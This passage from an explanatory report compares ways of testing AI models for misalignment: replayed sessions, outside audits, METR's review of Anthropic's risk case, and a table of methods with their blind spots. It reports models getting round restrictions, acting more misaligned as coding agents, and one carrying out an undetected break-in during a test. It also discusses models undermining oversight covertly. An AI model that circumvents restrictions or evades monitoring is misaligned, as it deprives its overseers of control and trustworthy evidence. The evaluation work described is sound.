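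Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview suggest which failures each part could catch. Attempts to get round a restriction, at a rate of one in 10,000 completions, would be well above the threshold for replays if the replayed sessions contained the kind of obstacle that provokes them. Clear dishonesty, at less than one in 500,000, would be below that threshold, so a developer would need a test that makes dishonesty much more likely to find it before release.

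Replays can also give a useful warning about agentic work. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 to simulate how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, and GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most of the categories it measured. OpenAI learned this before giving the model to its employees. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview fell short at that same stage, although the two companies were looking for different behaviours. OpenAI still describes replays as a complement to red teaming, not a replacement.

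Outsiders have had little opportunity to check OpenAI's fixed alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November, describes a six-week project to find out how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work at OpenAI's offices from early December. They will see selected internal tests and the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

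Transluce takes no payment and controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about the internal-only model. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce's own tools find behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, the evaluation could become one of the few direct comparisons of methods by someone other than the developer.

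### METR's review of Anthropic's case

A developer eventually has to combine the results of all its methods into one judgement about risk. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. It also claims that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that it would probably stop most narrower kinds before they caused a catastrophe.

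The first claim matters because the rest of the argument relies heavily on what Anthropic hasn't seen. If a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, a clean record lowers that chance to 1.1% if Anthropic would notice a real problem 90% of the time, but only to 7.2% if it would notice one 30% of the time.

In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version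 also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This argument gives little reason to expect that future models will be safe. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage or hide very well, a more capable successor may be less safe even if it gets the same scores on every alignment test.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. They couldn't run new conversations or audits for this review, so their conclusions concern the quality of Anthropic's evidence more than the models themselves.

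In a March review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with the company's low estimate of the risk, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence, and few tests can match the variety of public use, but it covers only incidents that somebody has noticed. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

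The table compares the main methods on the evidence so far. Costs are rough, since few developers publish them.

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Cost | Repeatability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tests | Known failures, and changes between models below the ceiling | Failures nobody wrote an item for, and differences among models with near-perfect scores | Manual work to build, cheap to run | High, until the items enter training data |
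| Adversarial conversation with people | Unexpected answers, and weaknesses that appear only after follow-up questions | Rare failures, hidden triggers, and actions that need a real task and tools | High for each conversation | Low for exact conversations, better for rankings and for individual failures |
| Automated audits | Many kinds of misbehaviour across thousands of invented situations | Failures in very long sessions, and anything the investigator doesn't think to try | Moderate, mostly computing | Good with the same investigator, scenarios and judge |
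| Replayed conversations | The rate of fairly common failures in ordinary use | Failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and new kinds of use | High to set up, then mostly computing | Good for the developer, limited for outsiders |
| Realistic tasks with tools | Reckless or forbidden actions when something blocks the model's progress | Failures in situations unlike the task | High, and risky without secure isolation | Good if others can rebuild the environment |
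| Monitoring of real use | Rare failures in situations nobody planned | Behaviour outside the monitor's categories, and records nobody searches | High volume, and the harm may already have happened | Low, because users and tasks keep changing |
| Users' reports | Problems that no monitor was looking for | Anything users don't notice or don't mention | Very low | Low, and no failure rate |
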